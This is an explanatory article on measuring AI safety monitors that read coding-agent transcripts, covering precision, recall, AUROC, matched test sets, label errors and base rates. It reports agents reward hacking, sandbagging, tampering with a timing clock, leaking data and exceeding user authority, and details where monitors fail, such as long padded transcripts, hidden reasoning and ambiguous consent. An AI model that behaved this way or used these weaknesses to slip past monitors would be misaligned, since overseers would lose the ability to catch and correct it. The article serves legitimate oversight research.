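# Evaluating monitors for AI systems: precision, recall and generalisation to unseen failure types

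## What a monitor is and how its verdicts are scored

Developers now run language models as agents, programs that take an instruction, call software tools, read the results and continue for many steps with little supervision. Most runs are harmless, but in some the agent deletes files it wasn't asked to touch, sends private data to an outside server, or rigs the tests meant to check its work. Developers don't have the staff to read every run, so they add a monitor. This is a classifier, often itself a language model, that reads a transcript (the record of one run) and gives it a suspicion score or a verdict. Reviewers then read only the flagged transcripts, a small part of the total, and decide what to do about them.

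Testers evaluate a monitor by running it on transcripts already labelled harmful or benign. A transcript is harmful if it contains behaviour the monitor should flag. The harmful transcripts may cover several failure types, such as gaming a test or exceeding permissions. The resulting percentages are easy to calculate, but it is harder to keep track of which transcripts each one is a percentage of, and to judge whether it would hold on transcripts unlike those in the test.

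### What goes in, what comes out, and who acts on it

A full transcript contains the instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Monitors differ in how much of this they receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges individual commands with real potential for damage before the coding agent runs them. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, score whole transcripts after the run. They also remove the reasoning, because it may be unfaithful, illegible or missing in future models.

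OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compared two monitors on a coding agent that was learning to cheat its unit tests. The monitor that saw the agent's reasoning and actions caught far more of the cheating than the one that saw only its actions. Access to the reasoning helps only when the reasoning contains some sign of the cheating. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a faulty reward often wrote reasoning that kept to the official task, or wrote hardly any, while the final output cheated. The monitors' worst failures were misses, and using a much stronger monitor model helped only slightly. A monitor's score therefore applies only to the kind of input it was tested on, so a score obtained with access to the reasoning does not describe how the same monitor performs without it.

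A monitor usually outputs a number. Storf and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10, which in their trials worked significantly better than a yes or no when few false alarms were tolerable. The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any transcript that scores at or above it. When the monitor refuses to answer or gives no usable score, Storf and colleagues record a 5, so these cases count as alarms if the threshold is 5 or lower.

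A monitor's flag may go to a person or trigger an automatic response. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and members of the company's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed the alerts. In Claude Code, a flag automatically blocks the command. The agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and a human gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

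### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is an off-the-shelf language model prompted with written instructions on what to look for. Storf and colleagues define a monitor as the model and its instructions together, so changing the wording creates a new monitor that needs its own test.

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model too, but the developer trains it further on labelled examples until it outputs a class or a score directly.

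A probe is a much smaller classifier, often a linear one, that reads the watched model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built all three kinds of monitor to pick out conversations in which a lot was at stake for someone. Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation.

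### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every verdict on a labelled transcript falls into one of four categories. In a test published in September 2026, for example, researchers had Kimi K3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, score 550 harmful and 547 benign transcripts of a coding agent. Both kinds came from the same set of tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
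|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 472 true positives (TP) | 78 false negatives (FN), or misses | 550 |
| Benign | 13 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 534 true negatives (TN) | 547 |

The standard metrics are all ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 472 / 550 = 85.8% |
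| Miss rate (false negative rate) | One minus recall | FN / (TP + FN) | 78 / 550 = 14.2% |
| False positive rate | Share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 13 / 547 = 2.4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged transcripts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 472 / 485 = 97.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 1,006 / 1,097 = 91.7% |

Metric names vary slightly between papers. For example, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for language-model monitors, uses the term "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate.

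Recall and miss rate use only the harmful row of the counts, and the false positive rate uses only the benign row. None of these changes if the testers double the number of benign transcripts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out this property for classifiers in general. Precision uses the flagged counts from both rows, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all transcripts in deployment that are harmful. Half the transcripts in the Kimi K3 test were harmful, and the share in real traffic is very different, so the test's 97.3% precision does not apply to deployment.

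Accuracy has the same problem, but worse. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about half the time on this test set and 99.9% of the time on traffic with one harmful run in a thousand. In both cases it would miss every harmful run.

Two other monitors in the same test show why a single figure can mislead. DeepSeek V4 Flash's precision of 94.0% was close to Kimi K3's, but it flagged only 267 of 550 harmful transcripts, less than half. GPT-5.6 Luna had higher recall than Kimi K3, 92.5% against 85.8%, but it also flagged 173 of 549 benign transcripts, nearly a third.

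### Moving the threshold

Those counts describe one threshold. Lowering it makes the monitor flag more positives and more negatives, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on classification, gives an example in which an intermediate threshold has a recall of 31% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. At the two extremes, the classifier labels either nothing or everything as positive.

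Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show the trade-off between false positives and misses in a working product. Its monitor has two stages, a fast filter prompted to err towards blocking and a slower stage that uses reasoning to review whatever the filter flags. Alone, the filter blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On the 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff used to measure the false positive rate, that is a drop from about 850 blocks to about 40. The miss rates are less certain because they rest on 52 dangerous actions. A rate of 17% means about nine misses, and one or two more or fewer would shift it noticeably.

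These rates are per action, and a run contains many actions, so a false positive rate means little without its unit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of checks, p is the false positive rate of each check, and the checks are assumed to be independent. With p at 5% and ten checks, the chance is 40%. Even Anthropic's 0.4% would produce at least one false block in about a third of harmless runs with a hundred checked actions if the errors were independent, which they probably are not.

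To see all thresholds at once, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and a perfect monitor passes through the point with full recall and no false alarms. The area under the curve, AUROC, condenses it into one number, 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing. It also has a direct reading as a probability. Pick one harmful and one benign transcript at random and call their scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

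AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

An AUROC of 0.9 means that if we pick one harmful and one harmless transcript at random, the monitor gives the harmful one the higher score nine times in ten, counting ties as half. Ties are common when scores run from 1 to 10, so counting them this way affects the result.

AUROC is suited to comparing monitors because it doesn't require agreeing on a threshold first. But it can be a very poor predictor of a monitor's usefulness, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. The attention-based probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

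Gao reports a more extreme case, in which a probe for detecting agents about to obey instructions planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Part of the gap again comes from the unit, since the AUROC was computed over single attempts and the false-alarm limit applied to groups of ten attempts at the same task. Gao also labels the result under-supported because the protocol required at least 40 harmful cases. Still, a few benign cases with very high scores can produce such a gap, because they barely lower the AUROC but raise the threshold above the scores of most harmful cases.

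One remedy is to report recall at a stated low false positive rate, as McKenzie and colleagues do. Another is to measure only the useful end of the curve, where false positive rates are low. Storf and colleagues take the area under the curve for false positive rates between 0 and 20% and divide it by 0.20, so a perfect monitor has a partial AUROC of 1 and guessing has 0.1.

Testers also have to choose the threshold on data separate from the test set. If they pick the value that looks best on the test transcripts, the reported rates will overstate the monitor's performance. Thresholds chosen on separate data still often miss their target. Those that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Small samples make this problem worse. Gao calculates that to be 95% confident that the false positive rate stays under 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign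 cases before any usable threshold exists. This minimum does not take recall into account.

### What "held out" can mean

A held-out example is a test transcript that the developers did not use to train, prompt or tune the monitor. Most evaluators say they use held-out examples, but these can still involve the same tasks, agents and kinds of harm as the transcripts used in development. A good score is evidence that the monitor generalises to new tasks, agents or kinds of harm only if the test included them.

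If a test holds out only examples, a good score supports the claim that the monitor has not memorised its tuning data and will do about as well on more examples of the same kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts and told Anthropic which ones the monitor had missed. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The monitor now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is decent evidence that the changes helped with more than the specific attacks Apollo had reported. The drop in the overall miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it also includes attacks Anthropic could tune against.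 Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Holding out tasks supports a broader claim, that the monitor works on jobs and software environments it was not tuned for. Storf and colleagues chose their monitor prompts using only synthetic transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 transcripts from five environments in which agents ran real code. The selected monitors scored partial AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.866. A monitor tuned on transcripts from the test environments scored 0.81, so unfamiliar tasks do not seem to have limited the other monitors' performance. However, the tuning and test data covered the same kind of harm. The researchers checked by hand that every harmful side task in the test fitted the definition of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) they had used to generate the tuning data.

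The watched model can also be new, because developers replace their agents often, and a successor may phrase things, plan and fail differently. To claim that a monitor will still work on the successor, testers need transcripts from a model that contributed nothing to the tuning data. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, produced every transcript in the Kimi K3 test, so the 85.8% recall is not direct evidence of recall on any other agent. Storf and colleagues used three agents, which is better, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written a set of the synthetic tuning transcripts. Probes are the most vulnerable to a change of agent, since they read the activations of one particular model. Gao treats monitors becoming stale after model updates as a separate problem that ordinary test scores don't resolve.

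Withholding a failure type means that the tuning data contain no examples of that kind of harm. For example, a developer might tune a monitor on data theft and sabotage, then evaluate it on agents that game their tests. Only this design provides evidence for or against the claim operators would most like to make, that the monitor will catch harm nobody thought to include. A prompted monitor may have been given no examples of the withheld type, but if its prompt describes that type, the test is easier than a truly unforeseen failure would be.

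Some evaluations change several of these at once. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trains detectors on five collections of agent transcripts and tests them on a sixth. Each collection has its own safety policy. The paper also tests AgentDoG, an existing classifier specialised for agent transcripts, on all six. Its macro-F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed for each class and then averaged) was 91.7% on one collection and 41.5% on another. This gap is a good reason to distrust any single benchmark, but we can't tell from it whether the tasks, agents, kinds of harm or labelling rules caused the difference.

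## Collecting, matching and labelling the harmful and benign examples

When a monitor does well on one test set and badly on another, the cause is often how the testers collected their transcripts. Harmful runs are rare in ordinary use, so testers have to produce most of them. Benign runs are plentiful, but most are so plainly harmless that they barely test a monitor. If the harmful and benign runs come from different sources, they will differ in ways unrelated to harm, and a monitor can score well by detecting those differences.

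### Where harmful examples come from

Real incidents are the most convincing source of examples but the smallest. The 52 dangerous actions in the Claude Code test came from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must capture and label it. Incidents that nobody noticed can't enter such a set, so it over-represents failures that people already catch. For later tests, Anthropic added a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of production sessions.

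Agents also misbehave during evaluations, where they attempt many tasks and any damage stays inside a test environment. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI agents, searched its old evaluation runs for examples for its MALT dataset. It looked for anomalous scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", used a model to help classify runs, and had people review every run of reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to score well). Nobody had told these agents to cheat, so the behaviour was natural even though the setting was artificial. But a keyword search is more likely to find agents that write openly about their misbehaviour, which are probably easier for a monitor to catch.

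The wording of the task also affects how much natural misbehaviour testers find. In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt omitted that statement.

Some failure types rarely occur unprompted. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), including the most severe. It therefore instructed a model to sandbag and hid the instruction from the monitor. This produced 1,505 harmful runs, far more than its search for natural examples had found. However, agents tend to mention the instructions they are following. METR's agent often wrote in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, remove these mentions. The same model also edited the reasoning from all the other runs,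 so that traces of editing would not mark a run as harmful. METR still warns that many of the prompted examples are obvious and may lack realism.

The easiest option is to have a language model write the harmful examples from scratch. Testers can then produce any number of examples of any failure they can describe. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outside parties, and its monitor missed 5.7% of them, compared with 17% of real dangerous actions. The two sets also differ in the kind of harm, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the examples being artificial. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not have agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. Generated data thefts probably raise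 the question of consent less often, which may be one reason the monitor missed fewer of them.

Synthetic examples can still be good enough for development, as they were for Storf and colleagues. Choosing between monitor prompts only requires synthetic data that ranks the prompts in a sensible order. Estimating a miss rate also requires the examples to be about as hard to catch as real ones.

### Where benign examples come from

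Ordinary traffic, such as the tool calls of Anthropic's staff, is the natural place to measure false positives because it contains what the monitor will see in use. But most of it is easy to classify, so a monitor can have a low false positive rate on it and still do poorly on the few benign runs that look suspicious.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts assembled "hard negatives", harmless questions that resemble such requests, such as how a famous data breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.1% of the hard negatives. The smaller Flash Lite flagged 0.7% and 25.5%.

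When the two kinds of benign example are mixed, the false positive rate depends on the proportion of each. Flash's rate would be 7.2% if half the benign examples were hard negatives, and 0.44% if one in a hundred were. These examples were single prompts and short conversations rather than agent transcripts, but the same arithmetic applies to any benign set. Reporting a separate rate for each kind is more useful.

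A third option is to run the same agent on the same tasks without the harmful behaviour. This stops a monitor from scoring well merely because database work looks riskier than writing documentation. AutoMonitor-Bench also pairs its harmful and benign examples. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of guardrails for agents, controls the comparison even more tightly by presenting each scenario in four authorisation contexts, which vary the permission around an operation. A monitor that only reacts to alarming commands will do badly, so the design is well suited to testing for the consent errors Anthropic found. However, the effective sample is smaller than the 160 test inputs suggest, because they come from only 40 scenarios and aren't all independent.

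Matched runs are poor evidence about the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because the testers deliberately chose tasks that gave the AI opportunities to do harm.

### Giveaways in a matched test set

The test set behind the Kimi K3 figures shows how hard matching is. Its builders took 550 transcripts from an existing collection of 2,644 successful attacks by coding agents. They had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, carry out the same 116 tasks without a harmful side task. Each task appears equally often in the harmful and benign sets, so a monitor can't use the task to tell them apart. The builders also limited the agent to one tool call at a time, to match the attack runs.

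The name of one argument still distinguished the harmful runs from the benign ones. When the agent ran a shell command, it called the argument "command" in the benign runs and "cmd" in the harmful runs, although both names work the same way. A text search for "cmd" would have achieved 100% recall with no false positives without detecting harm itself. The builders renamed the argument in the benign runs to match.

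The builders found another cue at the end of the transcripts. Every benign run finished with a call to a submit tool, but only 78% of the attacks did, because an attacker can sometimes reach its goal without submitting the main task. Flagging every run without that call would have caught 22% of the attacks with no false alarms, so they cut the submit step from all the transcripts.

An off-the-shelf model that reads one transcript at a time has little chance to learn that "cmd" is correlated with harm. A fine-tuned classifier or a probe is much more likely to learn this, because training reinforces any feature that separates the two classes. Testing on held-out transcripts does not reveal the problem, since they contain the same cue.

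The benign runs still averaged fewer steps than the attacks (24.4 versus 27.8), possibly because the attacking agent had two jobs. But the benign runs contained more text. Their agent used a text editor more often, and each editor call returned about 4,000 characters. Earlier refinement of the attack transcripts had also removed redundant checks, which could make the benign agent look more thorough. Lengthening the benign runs to equalise the steps would have widened the gap in text, so the builders left both differences in place, along with minor variations in how the agent worded commands.

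Testers can measure how much leftover differences between the harmful and benign examples matter by training a simple classifier on step counts, character counts and tool counts alone. If it separates the classes better than chance, part of any trained monitor's score may come from the same differences.

Human experts gave Claude detailed guidance for the sabotage attacks because it performed poorly without it, but nobody coached the benign agent. A monitor may therefore be detecting signs that an agent was coached and is working on two tasks at once, which an agent that misbehaves of its own accord might not show.

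### Screening benign runs with another model

The builders labelled a run benign if the agent had received no harmful side task. But an agent can do something alarming without being told to, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every benign run for suspicion. It gave 12 of the 550 runs a score of 7 or more. In nine, the agent had read a sensitive database key and then used it or built it into its solution, sometimes when the task didn't require credentials. In the other three, the agent had installed software from unauthorised addresses. The builders replaced all 12 with newly generated runs.

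There is a good case for removing those runs, since several look like genuine failures and a monitor shouldn't be penalised for flagging them. But the screening also used the original attack benchmark's grading prompt, together with descriptions of the harmful side tasks. It therefore removed the benign runs that a language-model monitor was most likely to flag, and the builders then tested language-model monitors on the remaining runs.

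Removing 12 runs out of 550 could have changed Kimi K3's false positive rate noticeably, because it raised only 13 false alarms in the whole test. If the 12 had stayed in with benign labels and Kimi K3 had flagged them all, its rate would have been 4.6% instead of 2.4%. Screening did not remove every run that a related model might flag, since GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged 173 benign runs. The circularity could also raise a monitor's false positive rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed to recognise a harmful run, that run would have stayed in the benign set, and any monitor's correct flag on it would have counted as a false positive.

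A similar problem appears when a model screens synthetic data. For *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), researchers generated 1,000 test samples, with 250 planned for each of four classes. Automatic checks rejected 11, and a judge model rejected another 102. Judging by the planned and final counts, the process removed 13 benign samples and 65 malicious ones, and it removed 13% of the hardest samples but 7% of the easiest. Malicious samples may be harder to write convincingly. But if the judge rejected some because it didn't recognise them as malicious, the remaining test is easier than the one the researchers designed.

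People then checked 100 of the 887 accepted samples and found 98% correctly labelled. This suggests that most of the accepted labels are right, although with only 100 checked the true error rate could be as high as 7%. The check provides no information about the rejected samples. To remove the circularity, people would have to read some of the accepted and some of the rejected samples and decide, for each suspicious "benign" run, whether to relabel it as harmful or keep it as a hard negative.

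### MALT

METR put much more human effort into MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors reviewed about a quarter of the transcripts by hand.

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs showing a labelled behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Runs in which METR prompted the behaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
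| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Runs presumed benign | 8,229 | No; METR expects 6% to have the wrong label |

The labels are fairly specific, because users may want to treat the behaviours differently. Under reward hacking, for example, METR distinguishes bypassing a task's constraints from ignoring its instructions. The sandbagging labels include sabotage, refusals, giving up early and imitating a weaker model. A run can have several labels. METR does not consider the labels' frequencies meaningful as base rates, because it searched for some behaviours and not others.

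To test monitors, METR split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk for context. The monitor then gave a score from 0 to 10. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, roughly what METR's researchers have time to review during an evaluation, these monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect, some of which isn't visible in the output.

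Nearly all the sandbagging came from prompted runs, so the 78% recall mostly describes how well a monitor detects a model that is sandbagging on request. The reward hacking was natural, which makes its 87% recall closer to what an operator wants to know, but that figure comes from about a hundred runs, and METR calls its estimates noisy. METR also found by other means that its monitors had missed some obvious cheating. In one run, the agent tampered with the clock that timed its code, and the monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0.

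METR compared each behaviour only with benign runs. When it also included runs with other labelled behaviours, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because a monitor asked about one kind of misbehaviour tended to flag the other. Whether an operator should count those flags as errors depends on what reviewers are supposed to receive.

MALT has giveaways too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all of the prompted harmful runs and none of the reviewed benign ones. METR chose it because it followed the instructions to misbehave much more consistently than the alternatives and its raw reasoning was available. In METR's published counts, 53 of the 98 reward-hacking runs have no visible reasoning, compared with 2 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. Flagging every transcript that has no visible reasoning would therefore catch 54% of the reward hacking at a false positive rate of 0.2%.

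METR's prompted monitors had no labelled examples to learn either pattern from, and giving them the name of the model they were watching did not change their sandbagging results. A classifier trained on MALT is at greater risk of learning these patterns. The 1,801 presumed benign runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could provide better-matched benign examples once people have reviewed them.

### Disputed and wrong labels

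For some failure types, careful reviewers can disagree about the same transcript. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a monitor for strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

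One of their examples comes from an existing honesty benchmark. In the prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks it whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the lie as fiction, with descriptions of its own posture and gaze. The benchmark's rules label this dishonest, but it is much less clear that the model was trying to deceive anybody. In another case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was wrong but honest.

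Testers can avoid some of this by taking labels from the agent's written reasoning, where an intention to deceive is usually unambiguous. But then they label any deception the agent doesn't write down as benign, so a monitor that catches only deception the agent admits to in writing would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues recommend changing details of the scenario to see whether the agent's behaviour changes with them, which takes careful work for each case.

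Labels based on what testers told the agent to do are easy to assign but can be wrong in both directions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers told a small Llama model to underperform on a maths test. It still answered 61% of the questions correctly, against 82% without that instruction, so many of its supposedly sandbagged answers contained no visible failure. The researchers used this separate model partly because the models they were investigating might have been sandbagging without any prompt, which would have left the "benign" examples badly mislabelled.

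Actions are easier to label than intentions, but reviewers can still disagree about them. METR counts a run as harmful if the agent attempts the behaviour, whether or not it succeeds, and acknowledges that an attempt can be open to interpretation. In the Claude Code incidents, reviewers have to decide how much a vague request authorised. If two reviewers disagree on 10% of transcripts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Testers who use only one reviewer's labels can't see this disagreement. They can instead have two people label a sample independently and report the monitor's results on the disputed transcripts separately.

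Wrong labels change the measured rates in a predictable way. Let *r* be the monitor's true recall and *f* its true false positive rate. Let *e*ₕ be the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and *e*ᵦ the share of "benign" labels that are wrong. If the monitor treats mislabelled transcripts like others of their true class, then

measured recall = (1 − *e*ₕ)*r* + *e*ₕ*f*

measured false positive rate = (1 − *e*ᵦ)*f* + *e*ᵦ*r*.

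A perfect monitor, with *r* = 1 and *f* = 0, therefore has a measured recall of 1 − *e*ₕ and an apparent false positive rate of *e*ᵦ. On MALT's unreviewed runs, where METR expects 6% of the labels to be wrong, a perfect monitor would flag about 494 of the 8,229 runs labelled benign and so would seem to exceed METR's 5% limit on false positives. If it also flagged all 1,676 harmful runs, its measured precision would be 77%. METR reports its monitor results on the reviewed runs only.

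Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when the false positive rate is low. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of benign ones, but 2% of the "harmful" labels and 2% of the "benign" labels are wrong, its measured recall falls to 88% and its measured false positive rate rises to 2.8%, nearly three times the true value. Ordinary traffic has the same problem, because some of the runs that testers presume benign may be harmful.

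This cap applies to a monitor that is right where the labels are wrong. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can score above the cap, which is another reason to be wary when a language model has labelled or screened the data used to test other language models.

### Short transcripts

Testers often use short transcripts because they are cheaper to generate, process and label. Kramár and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They compared short requests for help with cyberattacks to requests placed before, after or within very large amounts of code. The short requests were under 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The harmless long prompts, built in much the same way as the harmful ones, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

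| Monitor | Miss rate, short prompts | Miss rate, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The linear probe looked slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on short prompts but missed almost all harmful requests in long ones. It averages its score over the whole text, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when the prompt also contains hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

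Some probes that used the highest score instead had the opposite problem. One missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, probably because a longer text offers more chances for a stray high score. Training on long prompts largely solved the problem for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The two larger Gemini models did not get worse with length, so short tests don't overstate the performance of every monitor.

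For agent transcripts the evidence is thinner. In a small workshop paper, *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant email and file searches to runs in which an agent handles bank transfers. Their main monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the average scores for harmful and benign runs were almost the same, often because the monitor was too suspicious of benign runs. When a model first extracted the relevant facts and another step judged only those, the gap between the averages recovered to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, so the long transcripts still contained the necessary information.

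Lengthening the runs also changed their content, however. For three of the four kinds of violation, more than half of the text in the longest runs was padding, and the mix of tools differed greatly from the original. An agent that worked for a long time on a real task would produce a different sort of transcript. Testing on padded runs would still be better than assuming that a score from short ones carries over. The Kimi K3 test contained only about 30,000 characters of tool use per run, probably fewer than 10,000 tokens, so we can infer little from its results about an agent that has been working all day.

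### Why the examples should resemble real failures

In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor on the same tasks using harmful examples produced in different ways. Its miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the examples were produced. They concluded that evaluators need to argue explicitly why their examples are informative about deployment.

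That argument is harder to make for some claims than for others. METR wants to catch reward hacking in its own evaluations, and its examples are reward hacking that occurred naturally in them, so it mainly has to argue that future agents will cheat in similar ways and that its search did not miss the subtler cases. For sandbagging, it would have to argue that a model underperforming on request behaves like one that has decided to underperform. METR itself doubts this, because real sandbagging could be too subtle to detect by reading a single transcript.

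Testers sometimes argue instead that their examples are harder to detect than real failures, so the measured miss rate overstates the real one. This claim also needs evidence. An expert may have made an attack hard to spot in one respect, while the instructions used to produce it left obvious traces elsewhere. Real failures can also be hard to detect for reasons the testers never considered, such as an ambiguous request from a well-meaning user.

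Even a few real incidents can test whether synthetic examples are an adequate replacement. If Anthropic's synthetic data thefts had been a fair substitute for real dangerous actions, its monitor should have missed about three of the 52 real ones. It missed about nine, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred such tests.

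## From a balanced test set to precision in deployment

Even a carefully matched and labelled test set contains a far higher share of harmful transcripts than deployment does. They made up half of the Kimi K3 test, and an operator who found that share in real traffic would switch the agent off. Other tests also contain too many harmful cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations measured how the results would change if that share varied.

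### Why testers balance their test sets

If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, testers who sample ordinary traffic must label about 550,000 transcripts to find 550 harmful ones. With a balanced set, they need only 1,100 and can still measure both recall and the false positive rate.

These two rates carry over to deployment if the examples of each class are representative, because making harmful runs rarer doesn't change the monitor's score for any particular run. Precision, accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) don't carry over. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Kimi K3's F1 would fall from 91% to 7%. Its accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 97.6%, because nearly all the runs would be benign and Kimi K3 usually classifies benign runs correctly.

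Representative examples are hard to get, though. OpenAI has a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from severity 0 to 4. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 97.6% of its verdicts on 21 real severity-3 transcripts were severity 3 or higher. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline, the figure was 69%. If deployment produced three borderline cases for every clear one, recall across both would be about 76%.

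### The base-rate formula

Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Among *N* transcripts, π*N* are harmful, and the monitor flags π*rN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are benign, and it flags (1 − π)*fN* of those. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, so *N* cancels:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

In words, it is the base rate times recall, divided by that same product plus the benign share times the false positive rate.

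If one in 1,000 of 100,000 runs were harmful, Kimi K3 would flag about 86 of the 100 harmful runs and about 2,374 (2.4%) of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 86 of its 2,460 flags would be correct, a precision of 3.5%.

| Base rate | Kimi K3's precision | GPT-5.6 Luna's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 97.3% | 74.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 80.0% | 24.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 26.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 0.29% |
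| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% | 0.03% |

The formula is easier to remember as odds:

correct flags / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × *r*/*f*.

For Kimi K3, *r*/*f* is about 36, so a flag multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by about 36. The test set was balanced, so a flag raised the odds from 1:1 to about 36:1. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to only about 1:28.

Better recall would barely improve precision. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful run would raise Kimi K3's precision from 3.5% to 4.0%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 6.7%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, 28 times lower than the rate measured in the test.

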